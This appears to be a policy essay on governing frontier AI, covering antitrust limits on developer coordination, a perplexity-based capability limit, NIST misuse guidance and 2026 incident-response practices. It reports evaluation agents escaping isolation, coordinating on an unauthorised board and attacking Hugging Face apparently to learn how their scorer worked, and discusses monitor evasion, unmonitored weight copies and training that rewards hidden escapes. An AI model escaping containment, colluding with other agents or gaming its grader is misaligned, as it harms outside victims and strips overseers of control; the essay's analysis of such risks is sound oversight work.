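A brokerage that FINRA expels generally can't keep trading for the public, so even a firm that dislikes a rule has a strong reason to follow it. A developer that left the planned authority could keep selling its models and would lose only the authority's approval. The value of that approval depends on how customers, insurers and governments treat it. Leaving could be expensive if large customers refused to buy uncertified models, but the authority can't make them refuse.

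An authority with few members also depends more on each one. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can withstand the loss of one. If three founders each paid a third of the planned authority's budget, any of them could remove that third by leaving, and the staff would know this when they judged that founder's next model.

Government supervision also protects the firms. In November 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Alpine Securities, a brokerage FINRA was trying to expel through an expedited procedure. It held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not use that much government power unsupervised. If Congress later required developers to obey the planned authority, it would probably have to put the authority under a public agency, as FINRA is under the SEC.

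Self-regulation can fail badly even when a regulator oversees it. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, also owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at customers' expense. The Justice Department settled with 24 dealers in 1996. The SEC censured the association for failing to police its own market, and the association agreed to spend $100 million to improve its oversight.

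The two economists were able to catch what the self-regulator had missed because outsiders could see dealers' quotes. Developers publish much less about their tests. If an authority kept its members' results confidential, similar failures would be harder to find, and no agency comparable to the SEC would be looking for them.

### Which cooperation competition law allows

The Nasdaq dealers were competitors with an understanding about prices, which American antitrust law forbids. Developers who write rules together must also avoid breaking that law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds outright, above all agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or simply cut output. They judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition.

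Much safety work is fairly low-risk by this test. Developers who warn each other about a jailbreak, or agree on how to run a biology test, can still release what they like and set their own prices. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. The legally binding agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating in September 2026 looks similar. According to Fladgate, each company would test the other's commercial models for weaknesses and guarantee not to keep the other's data.

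An agreement to hold back stronger models is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. A sincere concern for safety might not be a sufficient defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

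Antitrust law gives standards bodies more leeway, but only if competitors don't capture them. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's rules allowed this recruitment, but the Supreme Court held that Allied Tube, one of the steel conduit makers, was not immune from antitrust liability. A safety standard written by three leading developers could similarly exclude a rival's product, for instance by requiring monitoring that works only when the developer hosts the model.

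A 2004 federal law gives standards organisations some protection in antitrust cases. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work, and an organisation that notifies the antitrust agencies faces actual damages instead of triple damages. To qualify, the organisation needs open procedures, balanced interests and a right of appeal. The law would do little for three developers who ran a closed body, because the body would not meet these requirements and the law does not protect member companies.

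In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to let frontier developers coordinate on safety standards. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. According to Fladgate, he warned that this could look like "moat digging", in which companies at the frontier make it harder for others to catch up.

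Ferguson's reasonable suspicion applies more to some kinds of coordination than to others. An antitrust waiver could cover testing methods, incident reports and delays tied to a stated danger, exclude prices and product plans, and expire after two years unless Congress renewed it. It could require companies to publish their agreements. Without a waiver, developers can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer would reassure their lawyers, but states and private competitors could still sue. Neither route would bind the European Commission, which enforces its own competition law.

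### A common limit measured by perplexity

Two months later, OpenAI proposed an agreement that would test these legal questions. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use the comparison to inform shared safety standards. He also proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

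Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of *N* tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47% (both are geometric means).

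OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. OpenAI saw sharp gains in cyber security and mathematics once scores fell below 0.8. At around 0.76, its models began to solve long-standing open mathematical problems.

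Pachocki expects further capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is his best argument for the measure, because an ordinary capability threshold covers only dangers that someone has thought of, whereas a general measure could prompt developers to stop and investigate before they know what to look for. He also thinks that AI could rapidly advance training methods as soon as 2027, outpacing improvements in monitoring.

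Under the proposal, developers would agree not to go below a set score until monitoring reaches a milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. OpenAI's post of 30 November turned this into two principles for shared standards. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers must prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold.

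### What perplexity would miss

Scores from different developers are hard to compare because, as O’Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, a score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters of code equally well, with a total loss of 200. A model that divides the text into 250 tokens scores 0.80, while one that divides it into 200 scores 1.00. The first would seem close to the region where OpenAI saw dangerous new abilities, and the second no better than GPT-3.5.

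Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this part of the problem, and both models then score 0.20. The choice of text is a harder problem, because OpenAI used its own code, which its rivals don't have, and a model trained mostly on code will predict code better than an equally capable model trained mostly on prose. The sample was also small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how it was measured, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

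A perplexity limit would also reverse the usual incentive to cheat on benchmarks, because a developer that wanted to continue training would want its model to predict the test text badly. The developer could leave similar text out of the training data and lose little ability elsewhere. An outside body would therefore have to keep the test texts secret, draw them from many subjects and run the measurement itself.

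Perplexity also leaves out everything developers do after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. Developers might therefore have made most of that progress without crossing a limit set slightly below GPT-4's score.

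Pachocki concedes much of this. According to Mint's *Explained*, he lists the difficulty of comparing labs, the lack of a direct link to a task people care about, and the failure to count reasoning. His fourth problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some of any text is unpredictable. If the lowest score is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the avoidable error, while one that improves from 0.68 to 0.64 removes half of it. If the lowest score is 0.30, the same two steps remove 8% and about 11%. Spacing successive limits by equal gains in ability would therefore require knowing the lowest score.

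Other companies have raised similar objections. Researchers at Google DeepMind said that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said that scores from different labs are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. O'Shei would rather test what models do in isolated environments, because perplexity can't predict how an agent will behave once it has access to real systems.

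The measure still has uses. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric to track and to build limits around. It also has an advantage over computing power, the measure in the EU's AI Act, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computing. Mowshowitz suggests that comparisons between companies can wait, since the most important thing at first is how quickly scores fall from one of a company's models to the next.

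That is useful for tracking progress but poorly suited to setting limits. If each developer agreed to improve by no more than 0.05 on its own scale, for example, the leading company would keep its lead. Companies behind it would have little reason to sign, and a competition authority could reasonably object.

The missing details matter more than the choice of metric. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Reuters found that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores and that OpenAI's later post doesn't say who would enforce the limits or what governments would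 do. Sam Altman called the limits a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

A common limit on capability is a prisoner's dilemma, so each developer needs to see that the others are keeping to it. OpenAI put itself at a disadvantage by publishing its scores, which show competitors where it stands. But its rivals would need to publish theirs too, and someone with access to their models would need to confirm the figures.

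### Who gains when the leaders write the rules

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere signed the whole EU code, which suggests that he doesn't oppose rules in general. However, he has his own interests at stake, because Cohere's framework scored lowest of the twelve that SaferAI rated, and demanding standards would be a greater burden on Cohere than on Anthropic.

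Rules can favour large companies without anyone intending it. If a set of required tests costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $200 million. Requiring the tests only for the most capable models would avoid most of this disparity, but smaller developers would still want a vote on the capability threshold, since the tests will apply to them if they catch up.

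Another objection is that a private body may replace public rules. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The public version of this body failed first, so the companies are at least partly filling a gap that the government left. They also keep asking for public rules. Altman called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council, and Amodei released legislative proposals a few hours before OpenAI's November post. But legislators who see a working authority may feel less pressure to pass anything. The founders could reduce this risk by writing into the body's charter that it will submit to a public regulator as soon as Congress creates one.

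Speed is an advantage of developers working together, though a smaller one than it looks. The Forum published six briefs and reports on evaluations and frameworks between July 2024 and June 2025, or about one every nine weeks. It could move this fast partly because none of these documents required a member to give anything up. The authority will move more slowly once it has to decide which test would stop a founder's release.

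Expertise is a better reason to involve developers. Their staff know which tests break down, how much effort it takes to draw out a model's abilities and how a safeguard affects a working product. That knowledge equips them to write testing methods and reporting formats, but not to decide how much risk the public should accept, a question in which developers have a direct financial interest. OpenAI comes close to conceding this in its 30 November post, which leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But the planned authority, as the companies have described it so far, gives society no way to make that decision.

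## How government guidance is made and used

Government agencies usually publish drafts of their guidance for public comment, while a private authority can keep its drafts private. NIST published two drafts of AI 800-1, its guidance on misuse, which the Frontier Model Forum hoped would make practices more consistent. The text changed substantially between the two drafts, and some of the changes made it harder for outsiders to compare developers.

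The first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), set seven objectives for developers: to anticipate how people could misuse a model, plan for that risk, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk of misuse, manage it before release, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about how they do this. NIST recommended practices for each objective and, for each practice, listed documents that would show whether a developer had followed it. On theft, for example, a developer would assess how likely different attackers were to steal the model, halt development if the risk was too high, and keep a summary of its security measures to share with the public or selected outsiders.

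More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out on 15 January 2025, less than six months after the first. NIST kept the seven objectives but retitled them. It added a section on other parties that handle a model, such as cloud providers and app stores, and appendices on types of test, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber attacks.

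President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance five days later. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. NIST's announcement mentions no later version, and AI 800-1 seems to have remained a draft. A company can follow a draft, but a customer or a judge has less reason to rely on an unfinished document.

### The Forum's four requests

The Frontier Model Forum welcomed the first draft and asked NIST to elaborate on four points. NIST acted on all of them to some extent.

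| Request | First draft | Second draft | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether developers should assess marginal risk | Compare the model with other available tools, without using the term | Uses the term and limits the whole document to marginal risk | Yes |
| Explain which outside experts are relevant | Consider consulting external experts on threats | Experts at more stages, and an appendix on working with specialists and government | Partly |
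| Warn about disclosing too much | Share as much detail as is safe | Also allows sharing sensitive details only with national security authorities | Yes |
| Distinguish models from systems | Mostly about models | Test both, but no definition of a system in the glossary | Mostly |

NIST also advised developers to measure marginal risk against a baseline that accounts for the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. In the earlier example of the hazardous laboratory step, a developer that followed the second draft would most naturally report an increase of two percentage points instead of 20. Like the baseline in Meta's framework, this one rises whenever any company releases a more capable model.

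NIST's main text doesn't specify whether to compare a new model with existing models as deployed or with their safeguards removed. If existing models refuse most dangerous requests, novices using them might succeed only 12% of the time, compared with 28% if the safeguards were removed. A new model with weak safeguards that raised the rate to 30% would then add 18 points rather than 2. NIST's choice of baseline also conflicts with the position of the EU's AI Office, which allows marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A developer that sells in both markets therefore receives conflicting official guidance on the question that the Forum wanted settled.

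The Forum asked whether "relevant expertise" meant scientific expertise. In the second draft, NIST suggests that developers involve experts when forecasting what a model will be able to do, describing possible attackers and designing tests. Under the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, developers assess what the model can do, subject specialists help analyse how it might help different attackers, and government agencies supply information about real threats. The main text still does not list the disciplines that count as relevant.

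NIST loosened its advice on the independence of red teams. In the first draft, it advised developers to rely on external experts who were "meaningfully independent" of the company. In the second, it lists independence as one of several factors to consider when choosing a red team, so a developer could follow the guidance using its own employees.

Something similar happened with disclosure. The Forum wanted a clearer warning that published tests could help attackers or end up in the training data of later models, which would then be trained on the answers. It suggested publishing some test questions and hiding the rest. NIST's first draft already called for only a representative subset of the test data, and the second gave developers more room to withhold sensitive details. NIST also rewrote a practice about accountability, a change the Forum had not asked for in its letter. The first draft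 called for developers to share information on their risk management with recipients who were independent of the company and could disclose its failings publicly. The second recommends sharing it with other developers, customers and others in the supply chain, "as appropriate", to advance the science.

The distinction between models and systems matters because a product often surrounds a model with instructions and filters, and may refuse a request that the bare model would answer. Testing one therefore reveals little about the other. NIST now suggests that red teams consider testing a model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product. Developers that published all three results would be much easier to compare.

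The Forum can't take sole credit for these changes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had also asked about marginal risk. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, states that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomes several changes that matched the center's earlier feedback. NIST credited the commenters as a group in its announcement, so outsiders can't tell whose argument persuaded the agency.

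### Thresholds disappear from the guidance

The Forum did not request the change that matters most for consistency. Under the first draft, each developer would identify a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable, then set and document a threshold for each type of attack. The second draft replaces this with advice to choose safeguards that suit a model's expected capabilities, taking the organisation's own risk tolerance into account. The developer documents how it chose the safeguards and why they are adequate.

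NIST never proposed common thresholds, so even the first draft would have let developers choose different ones. But outsiders could have compared those thresholds and asked why one company accepted a risk that another did not. General arguments that safeguards are adequate are much harder to compare.

NIST also softened its guidance on what to do if the risk is too high. The first draft mentioned modifying, delaying or cancelling a release, but the second dropped cancelling. An appendix to the first draft also raised the possibility of not developing a dangerous model at all, which the second draft changed to delaying development.

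Dropping the thresholds is defensible because measurement was so poor that many developers would have had to invent them, and an invented threshold can look more rigorous than it is. NIST acknowledged in a footnote that some objectives might not be achievable given the state of the science. Still, it could have asked developers to state their thresholds and how uncertain those thresholds were.

The new appendix on tests partly makes up for this, because it lets developers describe how closely a test resembles real misuse. A test may closely match the dangerous task, replace it with a safe equivalent, cover one step of it, require similar skills, or be deliberately easier. A model that fails a much easier task is probably not dangerous, but one that passes might or might not be. Anthropic's models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so those tests no longer offer much reassurance. If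 every developer labelled its tests this way, readers could see when similar-looking results supported different conclusions.

### Where NIST found its practices

NIST drew heavily on what developers had already written. The notes to the first draft cite the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic on how to describe threats. For monitoring, the notes cite policies that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others had prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

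Those policies existed because the British government had asked developers to publish them before the summit. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains that publication was meant to let the public see how companies carried out their voluntary commitments and to help companies learn from one another. The paper describes nine processes, including evaluations and the protection of model weights, and leaves developers to report what they did about them.

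The British government asked companies to publish their policies by a set date, and a company that published nothing would have stood out at the summit. Companies published policies in response, but the policies differed. NIST's advice was much more detailed, but there was no similar occasion on which developers would have to say whether they followed it. Governments could combine the two approaches by publishing a recommended practice and asking each developer to report by a fixed date how far it follows the practice and to explain any departures.

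Relying on existing practice makes guidance realistic, but it also reproduces the gaps in that practice. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, pointed to one such gap. AI 800-1 deals with people who misuse a model, and the institute asked for future guidance on accidents and on models that act against their developers' intentions. Two years later, NIST's next major document for frontier developers was about such behaviour.

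### How guidance can work without force

Guidance can give developers a common vocabulary, which takes little effort to adopt and helps most when they already want to coordinate. AI 800-1 had little visible effect of this kind. OpenAI published its current framework three months after the second draft and still measured biological risk against the tools of 2021 rather than those available now. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents, where discussions still covered the need for consistent terms and common reporting formats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

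A safety team can also use guidance as a checklist. For example, NIST's second draft of AI 800-1 recommends that a developer record each red team's goal, expertise, resources, time and access to the model. A team that had never recorded its testers' time would notice the gap, and would learn that a failed attack after two hours is weaker evidence of safety than one after two months. This benefit is plausible, and organisations reported similar ones from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, but nobody appears to have surveyed developers about AI 800-1.

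Customers have shown more interest. When the US centre, then called CAISI, asked for comments on the security of AI agents, more than 930 organisations and individuals responded, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Two groups representing American banks wanted voluntary guidance with practical examples, partly to support due diligence and compliance. Banks mostly buy AI systems from others, and a bank that asks every supplier the same questions can compare the answers. Participants at the May workshop discussed stronger contract terms on who must report an incident and to whom. A contract can make voluntary guidance binding, but only on the companies that sign it and only while the customer keeps requiring those terms.

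Guidance may also influence courts. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect NIST's latest practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed AI reasonably. These lawyers advise companies, and one contributes to NIST's consortium, but their prediction fits American negligence law. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found two tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tug owners did not supply them. A court can therefore expect a precaution that an industry has not adopted, and government guidance recommending that precaution would help a plaintiff argue that it was reasonable.

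There is better evidence that later work builds on guidance. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's advice on handling computer security incidents from a first publication in 1991 through three editions of its successor, SP 800-61, the latest from 2025. NIST now plans to adapt SP 800-61 to AI, with one part on cyber security incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. So far this is mostly NIST building on its own earlier guidance, although the agency is also drafting standards on testing.

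TechNet, a network of technology executives, wanted NIST to specify the results companies should achieve and let them choose how to achieve them. It gave aviation as an example and warned that rigid rules could "freeze security approaches in place" too early. This approach is sensible when someone can measure the result. But an AI agent's worst behaviour may occur only once in thousands of runs, so a company may not find out that it has failed until something goes wrong.

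### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

The agents were taking part in a cyber security evaluation at OpenAI and should have been isolated. METR investigated independently and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

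In an ordinary computer security incident, someone attacks an organisation's systems. This describes Hugging Face's experience but not OpenAI's, because OpenAI's system was the source of the attack. A developer in OpenAI's position that recorded only attacks on itself could have had no incident to report.

NIST began work on the guidance it issued in October before this attack, though the attack probably made it more urgent. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called on government to add AI to existing plans for responding to incidents. Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted that passage at the May workshop in *AI Incident Management*. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the October document as progress on the Action Plan.

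### Ten practices for agents that exceed their task

On 16 October 2026, CAISSI published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

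| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and management to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting. |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Inform the public. |

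The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the operators' controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an agent should have access only to what its task requires and should reach outside networks only through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. Operators should watch especially for ways to copy a model's weights or run the model unmonitored, because no shutdown switch could stop a copy running elsewhere. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before training or testing starts, or restarts after an incident.

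Operators can detect an escape by planting "canaries", decoys that an agent could reach only by leaving its permitted area. They should also test their monitors by attacking them, because the text a monitor reads might contain something designed to disable or mislead it. After an incident, people should verify the key facts with help from models outside the family that caused it. The 700 agents at OpenAI show why investigators should also check similar agents.

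Before restarting, the operator should show that its new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery", which addresses the problem, peculiar to AI, that a careless fix could make a model better at hiding. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor catches it escaping, the model can avoid the penalty either by not escaping or by escaping undetected, and the training favours both equally.

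Members of Task Group 8 of NIST's consortium gave feedback on the practices. The group works on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents, and NIST planned it for organisations that develop and evaluate them. These organisations know where containment fails, but their interests differ from those of the companies that an escaped agent might attack.

### One event, two records

The document's most useful contribution to consistency may be its definition of a "control incident". A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise a rule or control the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. The rule can be explicit or implied. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

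Suppose a developer asks an agent to retrieve a file from a practice server, but its staff have mistakenly connected the test network to the internet. The agent guesses a password, enters another company's server and copies a file from it. One developer might record this as a test setup error, because its own staff caused the problem and no outsider attacked it, while another might record it as a serious loss of control.

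Under the October definition, both should record a control incident. The agent went beyond the practice server, the implied limit of its task, without being told to. The staff's mistake doesn't change this, because the agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness caused by human error. If a firewall had blocked the agent at the last moment, the event would probably count as a near-miss.

If the agent had instead been following hidden instructions on a web page when it attacked the other company, the agencies would treat the attack as an ordinary security incident, because they count an attacker's instructions as instructions.

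Suppose two developers each have 40 such events in a year. In 12 the agent enters an outside system through a mistake in the test, in 20 a firewall stops it, and in eight it obeys hidden instructions from an attacker. One developer counts only attacks by outsiders and reports eight, while the other counts all unexpected behaviour and reports 40. With the shared definition, each reports 12 control incidents and 20 near-misses, and records the other eight as attacks.

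The definition narrows disputes about real cases but does not end them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that in some of Anthropic's incidents, the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. If a developer tells an agent to attack everything in a simulation, and the agent attacks a real company that it takes to be part of the simulation, the developer could argue that the agent followed instructions. The word "significant" is also open to dispute.

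In the TechRadar article, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the practices neglect the victims. About half of the incidents he counted reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. He also criticises the exclusion of hidden instructions. Developers have good reason to count these separately, because defending an agent against attackers is a different problem from keeping it within its task, but the distinction matters little to a company whose data the agent deletes.

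His figures also show why shared counting rules matter. Four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026, but he puts the number at more than 80. Some of that gap may come from undisclosed incidents and some from different definitions of an incident.

A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. The tenth practice is to inform the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate, and each company could say that it had done so. Outsiders could have held the companies to a recommended deadline, even a voluntary one.

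### A threshold that stays secret

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, directs national security officials to develop a classified way of measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A model that meets a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks developers to voluntarily give it access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies that would benefit from early access.

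If the same officials apply the same test to every participating developer's models, the measurements could be more consistent than any made under AI 800-1 would have been. Developers would not have to agree on how to interpret a text, and they could not choose the easiest test. Secrecy also has some advantages, because a published test could end up in a model's training data, and hostile governments might learn from a published threshold what American officials consider dangerous.

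But a secret threshold cannot serve as a common vocabulary, a checklist or a reference for customers and courts, and outside researchers cannot find its mistakes. The Federation points out that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the process. These centres already have secure facilities, and they don't depend on developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These steps would take time, but they could expose errors without revealing the test.

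### The office behind the guidance

Government offices that write guidance need staff who can keep up with the companies. CAISI has to test models, write guidelines and contribute to standards on a budget of $10 million a year. If a specialist costs $250,000, including overheads, that budget would pay for 40 people and no computing power. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to an Associated Press story that América TeVé published in Spanish.

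The centre has also lacked steady leadership. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. This turnover makes it harder to finish a document that takes several rounds of drafting, though the centre still published the October practices.

Its independence is in question as well. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but a loss of credibility would hurt the centre more than it would hurt a regulator, because developers have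 no legal duty to follow the centre's advice.

In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Without those reports, outsiders cannot judge whether the centre's experience of testing frontier models supports the October practices, which NIST based partly on that experience.

Voluntary reporting is the hardest part of the October practices to make work, because a developer that reports 20 near-misses will look more dangerous than a competitor that had 50 and reported none. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from a formal report to a designated government body. The October practices involve both. Developers should meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily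 send CAISSI and the NSA further details of control incidents and near-misses.

Legal advice may further discourage openness. The lawyers in the National Law Review note that the document does not address legal privilege, which can protect communications with lawyers from disclosure in court. They recommend that companies conduct investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate. Companies that do so have a reason to keep their findings private, because sharing them could forfeit the protection. This reason becomes stronger if courts are more likely to use the practices as a benchmark.

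Aviation has found a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report to NASA within ten days. CAISSI cannot punish developers either, but it also cannot waive penalties that a court or another regulator might impose.

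## Keeping shared practice in step with safety science

The Frontier Model Forum wants shared practices to change as safety science does, and its case for shared practice depends on those changes being made. Similarly, confidential reports from pilots make flying safer only if someone changes procedures because of them. To keep a shared practice current, someone has to gather new findings, a rule has to specify when they require a revision, the drafters have to change the text, and developers have to adopt the new version.

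### From a finding to a changed practice

Findings often arrive late. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model caused in May 2026, according to the Mitiga executive who criticised NIST's October practices in TechRadar. Government can be slow too. NIST held its workshop on AI incidents on 14 May but did not publish the findings until November, ExecutiveGov reported, so they came from a discussion held two months before the attack on Hugging Face. NIST now plans a standing community that would exchange lessons and rehearse incidents, according to MeriTalk. That could shorten the delay if developers share even the findings that embarrass them.

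A rule for revising a shared practice can set a schedule or name events that trigger a revision. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its standards at least every five years. NIST publishes its vocabulary of attacks on AI systems in dated editions. The 2026 draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), follows editions for 2023 and 2025. Readers can tell how old an edition is from the year in its title, but the year doesn't oblige NIST to write the next one.

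An event-based rule could work faster. For example, drafters could promise to reopen a test within 60 days once models from two developers pass it almost every time. Anthropic's models already pass most of its quick biology tests, so a similar rule at Anthropic would have forced a revision. Without a rule, someone has to argue for each change, and any company that benefits from the old text can oppose it.

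Changing a text takes time, even when everyone agrees that it is out of date. In its report on the May workshop, NIST warns that traditional ways of responding to incidents "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI. The agency therefore plans to adapt SP 800-61, which it last revised in April 2025, almost 13 years after the previous revision. Consultation alone can take months. On 24 November, NIST opened a 90-day comment period on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which covers measuring how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

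Developers may also adopt the new version late or not at all. When ISO revised its information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, in October 2022, certified organisations had three years to switch. Guidance has no such deadline. OpenAI, for example, kept its 2021 baseline for biological risk after NIST recommended a different one.

### How far models advance while people write

A rough calculation shows how much these delays matter. METR measures the length of task that an AI system can complete by how long the task takes a skilled person, and usually quotes the length at which the system succeeds half the time. Anthropic estimated in June 2026 that this length was doubling roughly every four months. If so, it grows over any period by a factor of

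2^(months ÷ doubling time).

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework took about two years, from January 2021, when Congress ordered it, to January 2023. The October 2026 incident practices came out 97 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate longer doubling times of seven months for software development and five months for cyber security, though these are for capabilities in general and not specifically for task length.

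| Time to produce the text | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
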